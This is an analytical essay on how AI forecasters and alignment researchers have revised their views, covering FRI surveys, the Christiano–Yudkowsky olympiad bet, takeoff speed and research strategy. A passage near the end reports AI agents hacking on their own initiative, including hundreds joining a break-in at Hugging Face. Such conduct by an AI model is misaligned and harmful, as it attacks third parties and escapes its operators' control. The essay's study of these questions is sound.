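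Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether this difference is fair. One suggested that the concerned need longer arguments because they predict a break with history, while sceptics can point to the historical record. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for needing them. A third asked whether the concerned also trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, that looks like special pleading. FRI could test this by giving both groups multi-step arguments about unrelated questions that will soon have answers.

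*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts the premises behind such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In FRI's study, the groups hardly differed on moral premises. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The groups also made similar forecasts about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. They disagreed mainly about causes, such as whether a capable system would tend to develop goals that conflict with human survival, and whether people would notice in time. Experiments on today's models can only partly answer those questions.

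Commitment is the remaining possible explanation, and one reader who replied to FRI argued that it affects the two sides unequally. If AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This is plausible, but the sceptics also had something to defend. FRI had recruited them for the low estimates they gave in the tournament, and they had a reputation for good judgement. FRI published everyone's forecasts under aliases, so neither side risked much public embarrassment by changing its mind.

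The study can't separate the effect of commitment from the effect of priors, because the two groups' starting estimates did not overlap. The highest among the sceptics was 3%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 4%. A better test would recruit people who all start at about 5% and show them the same new evidence. Some would have built careers on AI risk or on dismissing it, and others would have no stake. If those with a stake changed their estimates less than the others, whichever side they were on, that would be good evidence that commitment slows belief change.

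## Have experts' forecasts moved as AI advanced?

The sceptics and concerned participants who argued for eight weeks in 2023 had little new evidence to discuss. Much more has emerged since, as AI systems have passed tests that most forecasters expected them to keep failing for years. FRI has now asked some forecasters the same question again.

### How the 2022 forecasts fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose participants rarely persuaded one another, also included questions that would be settled within a few years. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on which two alignment researchers had also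 made a public bet.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

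Each ratio is a likelihood ratio favouring the experts' outlook on AI progress. The four outcomes are almost certainly not independent, because faster overall progress in language models would have produced all of them. The combined ratio is therefore probably much closer to the single-question ratios than to the figure of about 65 that independence would give.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, though, where both groups expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect more change in their own subject, which happened to be right for AI. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could be due to chance.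 Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risk. An outsider who can't judge the arguments about AI risk therefore can't use participants' track records to choose between an estimate of 0.1% and one of 25%.

This doesn't prove that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated. With 169 participants at most, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would be hard to tell from zero, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who habitually gives low probabilities would have done well on those and badly on AI, and the two effects could cancel out. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by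 then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

### Asking the same people again

The tournament shows how accurate the forecasts were, but not whether anyone revised them afterwards. FRI set up a standing panel to track those revisions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, who answer a survey every month alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

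The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who completed two of its surveys, including 264 experts and superforecasters. The first survey was in the summer of 2025 and the second in April and May 2026. Both asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a 10-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

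| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered twice, so these changes show that forecasters changed their minds, though only slightly, and can't be explained by newcomers. Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI the most in the tournament, moved about twice as far as experts. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 points to 0.17, whereas it would have persisted if their views had been entrenched.

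Among individual participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. One point is the difference between electricity and agriculture, so even some participants who stayed within a point may have really changed their minds. Some of the large movements are probably noise, since people won't place AI at exactly the same point on such a scale nine months later even if their opinion hasn't changed. If noise raises answers as often as it lowers them, it could account for most of the large rises as well as the falls.

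### How far should they have moved?

In the first survey, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would reach at least level 9 by 2040, and in the later one they gave 35%. These figures cover everyone who answered each survey, not only those who answered both. The change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.14. An expert who thought the events of the nine months between the surveys were twice as likely in a world heading for level 9 or above as in one that wasn't should have gone from 32% to 48%.

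Nobody wrote down in 2025 what each level of the scale would imply for the spring of 2026. Someone who already expected rapid progress had no reason to change their forecast when it came. The scale also measures effects on society, so a panellist could be astonished by a new model and still expect hospitals and governments to take decades to use it.

Another approach avoids choosing a likelihood ratio. If someone follows Bayes' rule, how far their forecast typically moves depends on how much of their uncertainty has been resolved:

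typical movement = standard deviation × √(share of variance resolved)

An expert might be uncertain about the final level by a standard deviation of one point. If that uncertainty resolves evenly between mid-2025 and the end of 2040, nine months resolve about 5% of the variance, and a forecast typically moves 0.22 points. The experts' average rise of 0.20 is close to this, and the superforecasters' is nearly double. But if the period was unusually informative and resolved 20% of the variance, a forecast would typically move 0.45 points, and both groups moved less than that.

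By either version of the formula, the average movement doesn't look like stubbornness. It is harder to explain why a quarter of participants moved by more than a point, but inconsistency seems a likelier reason than learning. The formula can't show whether people moved in the right direction, which we can only judge from outcomes.

### Forecasts that events overtook

METR measures the longest software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the spring survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest task length at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already most of the increase the panel had expected by the end of the year.

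The experts' forecasts also imply different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate the figure would reach eight hours around September 2027, yet the median expert gave 2030. The median superforecaster gave 2028. Experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, or many may simply have felt that eight hours, a full working day, was further away.

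Between August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers 277 experts, reports a median of 60% by 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. The technology writer Victoria Bazir puts their figure for 2030 at 20%, or about 4 percentage points a year if spread evenly.

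Within 13 months, on September 8, 2026, an internal OpenAI system proved that solutions to the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers.

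The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes a deliberately unhurried process for awarding the prizes, which depends on human understanding as well as correctness. But FRI had asked about solving a problem rather than awarding a prize, and AI had helped to solve two.

The event's early arrival doesn't make a forecast of 60% by 2040 wrong, but the outcome favours the quarter of experts above 81% over the quarter below 30% by a likelihood ratio of at least 2.7. The early date favours people who expected rapid progress by an even larger ratio. Williams reports that after Navier–Stokes, superforecasters on FRI's panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a further Millennium problem by the end of the year. Ten per cent in a few months is a far higher rate than 20% in five years, so forecasters seem to have become much more bullish, although the two figures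 come from different groups. The Riemann proof still surprised most of them.

An event given a 10% chance will sometimes happen, but the misses in the tournament, the METR forecast and the Millennium questions were all underestimates of AI progress. A well-calibrated forecaster should overestimate progress about as often as they underestimate it. These cases overlap and two of them concern mathematics, so they may exaggerate the pattern, but they suggest that superforecasters and experts have been adjusting their forecasts in the right direction too slowly.

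### A badly worded question

The panel's most quoted result is one of its least reliable. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. In the first release of their paper, Murphy and colleagues presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

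Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. One expert might think rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expect 95% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. Another might give it a 25% chance and expect shares of 80% and 4%. Both should answer 23%:

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%

The researchers corrected the text but couldn't correct the answers. At least one superforecaster admitted answering with a plain probability, and others probably did the same. FRI chose this wording because it can score a forecast of the panel's future vote but can't easily score an opinion about whether progress was "rapid". It could have asked for both the forecast and the opinion.

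Critics also objected that the slowest scenario already assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that load dishwashers. No scenario matched the views of people who expected less, though FRI had asked only for the best match. In mathematics, the scenario now looks too slow, since it assumes AI rarely produces novel solutions to difficult problems. The criticism doesn't undermine the METR and Millennium forecasts or the comparison of the 264 panellists, who were answering a different question.

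### Forecasters who revise in public

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, cannot change its forecasts unnoticed the way panellists can. It made its reputation with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that depicted AI taking over coding and then AI research within about two years. The group has since changed its dates, so committed positions do not always stop people from revising their forecasts.

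The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Some journalists treated the first revision as the failure of a firm prediction. The group replied that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. Its main milestone is now the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An August update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

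In that update, the AI Futures Project also estimated that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. So while FRI's panellists mostly expected too little, this group had expected somewhat too much. Its new forecasts rely partly on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and put the milestone at 20:

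months remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028, but the date depends heavily on the starting uplift. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and 4 moves it to about September 2027.

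Forecasts based on uplift, company revenue and METR's task lengths all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the forecasters chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Later comparisons will also need care, because since August the group has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible, leaving out any slowdown that governments impose.

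The group may have made its revisions less damaging to its reputation by saying in advance that they would go both ways. In Prendergast and Stole's model, people underreact because a large revision makes their earlier judgement look poor, but this group publishes quarterly updates and so has told its audience to expect revisions. Even so, it has moved its dates by a year or two and kept the view it is known for. The median expert on FRI's panel, who had seen much of the same evidence, expected AGI around 2050 if it arrives this century. Their definitions of AGI differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of two decades between the forecasts.

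### Movement on capabilities, and on risk

Experts' forecasts about AI risk show much less sign of movement than their forecasts about what AI can do. The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys, their forecast of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys.

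The risk estimates may have stayed constant partly because people favor round numbers. The capability forecasts are shaky too. The 2023 respondents gave 2116 as the corresponding year for automating every occupation, much later than for tasks, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Each survey also drew a new sample from a fast-growing field, so it can't show whether researchers changed their minds or were replaced by others with different views. FRI's panel can distinguish the two, but only if FRI repeats its questions about risk.

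The Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey shows how someone could expect faster AI progress without becoming much more worried. It asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. If we leave out the moderate scenario for simplicity, an expert with these estimates who raises their credence in rapid progress from 20% to 40% should raise their overall estimate from 3.6% to 5.2%. That increase is a sensible response to a large change of mind about capabilities, but a survey with a few hundred respondents could easily miss it.

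The panel also expects faster progress to bring benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert put US life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. People can therefore agree that AI is advancing faster than they thought but disagree about whether to welcome it.

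The Riemann proof, which an AI helped to produce, had this effect almost at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had imagined an AI that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware. Williams suggests instead that the abilities needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Bostrom's story was a thought experiment about a far more capable system, so a sceptic can't easily cite the harmless proof against it. Nor had anyone registered in advance how probable a harmless proof would be if AI were dangerous and if it weren't.

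Estimates of risk also depend on how governments and companies respond, which forecasters may predict less well than capabilities. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about technology mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. The AI Futures Project's own August assessment fits this. It found that coding automation was broadly on track, but that China had not consolidated its AI projects, which *AI 2027* had predicted for mid-2026. It found the largest error in the prediction of how much public attention AI would get.

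## How have the main disputes in alignment research moved?

Unlike members of a forecasting panel, alignment researchers who argue with each other have rarely committed to numbers that events can prove wrong, so both sides can usually explain whatever happens. Three of their disputes are now old enough that we can compare what people said beforehand with how they explained the outcome. In the dispute over takeoff, two opponents did write down probabilities, and one of them said in advance how much he would change his view.

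### How sudden will takeoff be?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued about takeoff on their shared blog. Yudkowsky expected that once an AI could improve its own design, each improvement would help it find the next. The AI might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours, and a single small team could end up with a system more powerful than everyone else's combined.

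Hanson thought that useful knowledge consists of many small pieces, which firms discover separately and then copy or sell, so no project would get far ahead of the rest. Judging by the earlier shifts to farming and industry, he still thought the economy might one day double in weeks or months, but with much of the world speeding up together.

Yudkowsky and Hanson have disagreed about the evidence since 2008. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and within days surpassed the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, because a fairly simple design had quickly surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game. Hanson replied that mastering one game is little evidence about a system that has to do everything. Neither had said in 2008 how probable such a program would be under each view, so they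 had no agreed likelihood ratio.

By 2018 the main defender of gradual change was Paul Christiano, who had written papers on MIRI's kind of theory before working on language models at OpenAI. He proposed a testable definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

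When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in November 2021, they looked for something to bet on. In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky lists three events he had thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own: the four-year doubling, ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, and a company or government spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until after the world had faced the danger. That left the doubling, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only once a very fast takeoff was under way. Christiano offered to concede early, for example if the economy grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before, but he admitted that even then the bet would pay out only right before the end.

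Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, judges in *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the alignment field, that events have vindicated Christiano's case for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky first predicted. A good deal of evidence supports this. Several large companies have systems of similar ability, no small team is far ahead of them, and investors spent heavily on AI well before it could do most jobs. Ngo cites a figure of 39% for AI investment's share of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

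This evidence is mostly about the approach to human-level AI, where Christiano looks right so far. The dispute was also about what happens afterwards, which worried Yudkowsky most and is still unresolved. World output hasn't yet doubled within four years, let alone within one. Ngo also reports that several researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously an imminent "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so fast that progress no longer has to wait for more chips. That is close to the mechanism Yudkowsky described in 2008, although it would start inside companies with enormous computing budgets.

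### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on only one bet, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher number if he wanted more credit for winning, and eventually treated his prediction as exactly 16%.

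| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour | An observer who starts at even odds ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 0.91 | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

The stakes were unequal because both men thought gold unlikely. Christiano said Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit for winning, which means a doubling of the odds, while he himself would get an eighth of a bit for winning.

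A factor of two is also probably too large an update on whose general picture of AI to trust. The two forecasts came from a few hours' thought about a contest, and someone could share Christiano's views on takeoff while knowing more than he did about how machines prove theorems. Christiano wrote that it would be reasonable not to change one's views much either way. One reader thought a win should raise the weight given to Yudkowsky's views by only about 5%.

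Christiano also said beforehand what he would conclude about larger questions if an AI won gold. The last column below follows from his other numbers, because his credences after the two possible results, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to his starting credence.

| Claim | Credence in 2022 | After a gold | After no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the world by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
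| Takeoff is hard (abrupt) | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

The move from 30% to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, meaning he thought a gold was a little more than twice as likely in a world heading for an abrupt takeoff as in one that was not. He also warned that the bet had little bearing on his main reason for expecting gradual change, which was that progress is smooth in areas where many people already invest heavily. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a jump there would be less surprising.

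In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced that their language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, while three former medallists graded each of OpenAI's proofs, according to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. Neither model solved the sixth problem, the hardest. That result was consistent with Christiano's separate forecast, which gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He had also written in advance that a gold without the hardest problems would shift his views in the same direction, but somewhat less.

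He conceded the bet, and the prediction market on it paid out accordingly. One participant in the original discussion said that by then they had lost track of "what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

Christiano gave his fullest explanation of his forecast a few months before he lost, in a statement on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He recalled that his first snap judgement had been that 2025 was totally out of reach. Within a week he raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, without having seen any progress in AI. He suspected that wanting to be consistent with his first answer had kept his final number too low, as Prendergast and Stole's model predicts. It is unusual for anyone to admit this about a live bet. But he thought the larger cause was that progress in AI mathematics had been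 near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year when the gold threshold was low, by solving geometry problems and other types that suit machines. The general-purpose language models that won instead, writing proofs in ordinary prose, were a bigger surprise, but the terms of the bet gave no extra credit for that.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was nearly uninformative. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad in May, and the company's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. So five of the problems were no harder than what AI could already do, and the sixth was far harder than anything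 it had solved. The article argues that the contest did show reliability, because the models had one attempt at each problem and left no gaps in their five proofs. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, which Epoch AI published before the contest, had already separated results that would generate hype from results that would show something new, so Epoch AI didn't invent this standard to explain the medal away.

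The argument doesn't cancel Yudkowsky's win, because the two comparisons start from different dates. Epoch AI asks what someone who had followed AI until June 2025 should have learned in July. The bet covers what someone in early 2022 should have learned over more than three years, and most of that evidence arrived before the medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a series of median forecasts of when an AI would win gold. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024, so the largest revision came three years before the event.

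It's also unclear whether the gold favours abrupt progress. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from tasks of about 20 minutes, which OpenAI's o3 model could do fairly reliably, and allows for nine more months of progress inside the laboratories. If task length doubles every three months, it reaches 160 minutes, well above the average of 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 95 minutes, which is just enough. The calculation appeared after the result, so its author could choose the doubling time already knowing the outcome. Still, a medal roughly on a smooth trend is what Christiano's general picture would suggest, even though his specific forecast missed it.

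Yudkowsky's forecast was not unusual either. One reader said in 2022 that most people in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and another gave 30%, which beats Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of nearly two. Christiano had said he was uneasy about the bet for this reason and would have preferred one in which Yudkowsky held the more contrarian position. The result is better evidence that Christiano underestimated AI's progress in mathematics than that Yudkowsky's theory of takeoff is right.

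### Does it help that AI understands what people value?

Older arguments that alignment is hard often started from the difficulty of saying what we want. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, flinging her body clear. You could add conditions that she must be alive and unhurt, but you would never finish the list. As late as 2019, researchers were working out how a robot could infer from finding a vase still standing that people don't want it knocked over.

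Modern language models answer such questions easily. GPT-4 would have said that the mother in the burning building should come out alive, and it could have listed a dozen other conditions nobody had mentioned. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that this should count against the older case for pessimism. As he read them, MIRI's writers had thought it would be very hard to get a usable function that ranks outcomes roughly as a thoughtful person would. Developers now had one, could question it in plain English and could use its answers to train other systems. Barnett argued that one part of the problem had therefore turned out easier than MIRI expected, and that its members should say so. He didn't claim that this solved alignment, since a model can describe good behaviour without being motivated to behave well.

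Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that he had misread them. They said they had always assumed that a superintelligence would understand human values, because understanding people is useful for almost any goal, and that the hard part was getting it to care about those values. Yudkowsky later made this point in a note added to the 2007 essay, saying that the story was about how much information a machine's own preferences would have to contain.

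MIRI's reply predates GPT-4. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, published an essay in 2013 titled "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care." But Barnett's narrower complaint still stands. MIRI researchers also wrote in the 2010s about how to teach a system values from examples, and they treated it as an open problem. Someone could believe that a superintelligence would eventually understand us and still be surprised that developers got a good judge of human values so early, in a form they could use before anything dangerous existed.

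How much someone should update depends on what the pessimistic view implied beforehand. Suppose optimists would have given a 90% chance to such a judge arriving early, and pessimists 50%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8 in the optimists' favour, and someone with 80% credence that alignment is very hard should drop to about 69%. If the pessimists would have said 85%, the same person should drop only to 79%. Nobody asked the pessimists for a number in 2015, so both sides now reconstruct it from old essays and find passages that support their own position.

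Quintin Pope, another critic, disputes the pessimists' expectations about later systems in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, his response to a 2023 podcast interview. He argues that improvements in AI's abilities have usually worked well with the alignment techniques already in use, and probably will continue to. Yudkowsky worries that AI will acquire a more truly general intelligence than today's systems have. Pope answers that the learning process evolution gave humans and the one developers use now are both already quite general, so he sees less reason to expect that pattern to end.

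Pope's pattern has mostly held since. Training models on people's ratings of their answers has continued through several generations of much more capable systems. But the most important prediction is about systems that could defeat human oversight. Both views are compatible with the method working up to that point, just as both are compatible with steady progress before takeoff.

By 2026, some people who work on aligning language models said they had lowered their estimates of the danger, mainly because of how these models had turned out. One participant in that year's discussions wrote that technical safety had become surprisingly good. Ngo replied that this was a bizarre thing to say after a run of incidents in which AI systems had hacked on their own initiative. The July break-in at Hugging Face bears directly on the dispute with Barnett. The agents could surely have explained, if asked,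 why people wouldn't want them to attack another company, but hundreds of them joined in anyway. That is fairly good evidence that current models can know what people want without caring about it. It is weaker evidence about how hard this is to fix, because an optimist can point out that developers had trained those agents to score well and can change what they reward.

### Theory first, or experiments?

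The dispute over research methods overlaps with the other two, because people who expect a sudden takeoff have less hope of learning from mistakes. MIRI's researchers worked on agent foundations, the mathematics of what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself. Nate Soares described the aim in 2015 as finding the problems that would remain unsolvable even if the task were much simpler. In a 2018 dialogue, Yudkowsky compared this to working out Newton's laws before trying to steer a rocket, and warned readers not to expect the research to lead directly to an application.

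Christiano, by contrast, thought people might build human-level AI by scaling up existing methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AI and argued that researchers should try to align it. *What just happened?* grants that his forecast has held up, but Ngo is much more critical of the research strategy that went with it.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Christiano and others took it up as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. The technique did produce a much better product. In OpenAI's own tests, raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than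 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. ChatGPT used the technique and brought billions of dollars into a race that alignment researchers had hoped to slow.

Christiano has defended the work, arguing that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on good sample conversations. Ngo thinks the comparison between the small and large models makes that hard to believe. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, pointed out that the small model had trained on the preferences of the same raters who judged it, which makes the comparison less decisive. Ngo accepts that this objection is plausible but thinks it changes little.

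Christiano also argued that holding back would make later progress more abrupt, because if companies neglected language models for a few years, easy improvements would accumulate until somebody noticed them. He would rather dangerous systems arrive when training one costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, since at $1 billion spending could still rise very quickly. Ngo objects that people concerned with safety used this reasoning to justify speeding up algorithmic progress, investment and public awareness, until hardly anything was left that could slow progress later. Neither can test his view, because that would require comparing what happened with a history in which researchers held back.

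Ngo's retrospective has drawn plenty of criticism, some of it from people who share his worries. One reader suggested a more mundane explanation for what went wrong: advancing AI was much easier than aligning it, and any group drawing attention to powerful AI would have tempted some people to build it. If that is right, it's not obvious that anybody had a better option. Another reader, from a small research group that says it kept several ideas for improving language models to itself in 2023, pointed out that nobody gets credit for holding back. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI on principle, but people listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked there. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a response to the retrospective, quotes Ngo's list of current strategies that he thinks repeat the old mistakes, including trying to make the US government take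 advanced AI much more seriously.

Critics have also questioned whether this account is too favorable to the theorists. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the same debates, argued that MIRI's own plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team was not cautious. Others said that agent foundations had produced little of use, and that intelligence may be too messy for a theory as clean as physics. Ngo's answer is that physics and biology also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton and Darwin. That is true, but so did subjects for which no one ever found such a theory. The most telling comment came from an early contributor to the theory, who still loves the work but said it has little connection to the AI systems people are building now.

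MIRI, meanwhile, changed course without joining the experimenters. In early 2024, it announced that it would put most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This was a large change in strategy, but MIRI's view of how hard alignment is either stayed the same or became more pessimistic. Whether MIRI looks stubborn therefore depends on which of the two is measured.

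The field moved towards experiments mainly by growing, as few of the original theorists converted. Theory went from most of alignment research to a small part of it because most of the people who arrived after about 2016 worked on neural networks. Ngo moved the other way, towards theory. In 2021 he opened his side of a debate with Yudkowsky, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, by observing that AI had solved challenges such as chess with far less generality than people had expected it to need. At the time he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations, and he took it up only around 2024, after working in engineering, philosophy, forecasting and policy. He now thinks the old dispute left out the possibility that people build AI without understanding it and then use a theory of intelligence to align it. If he is right, there is some reason to keep both programmes going, beyond the general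 case for dividing a field between rival approaches.

### Those who moved and those who didn't

The famous converts people often cite can't show which way informed opinion is moving, because they aren't a random sample. Suppose that out of 500 senior researchers, 50 become more worried about AI and 50 become less worried. If journalists report half of the first group and a tenth of the second, readers will hear about 25 researchers who became more worried, five who became less worried, and none of the 400 whose views stayed the same, although opinion hasn't shifted on balance. The converts' reasons for changing their minds can still be useful.

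Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He attributed the change partly to his work on designing computers that work more like brains, which led him to think that digital systems have a decisive advantage, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and then share it all at once.

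Yoshua Bengio changed his mind in the same months, after using ChatGPT, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He had known the arguments for years, and has written that he found it hard to accept that his life's work might do great harm.

Both had reasons to resist the new view and reasons to accept it. They had built careers on neural networks, and it's painful to decide that one's own invention may be dangerous. But they had also spent decades insisting that neural networks would work, and fearing them means believing that they work extremely well. The new view strengthened their best-known scientific position, so we should be careful about taking their example as proof that committed people give up their commitments.

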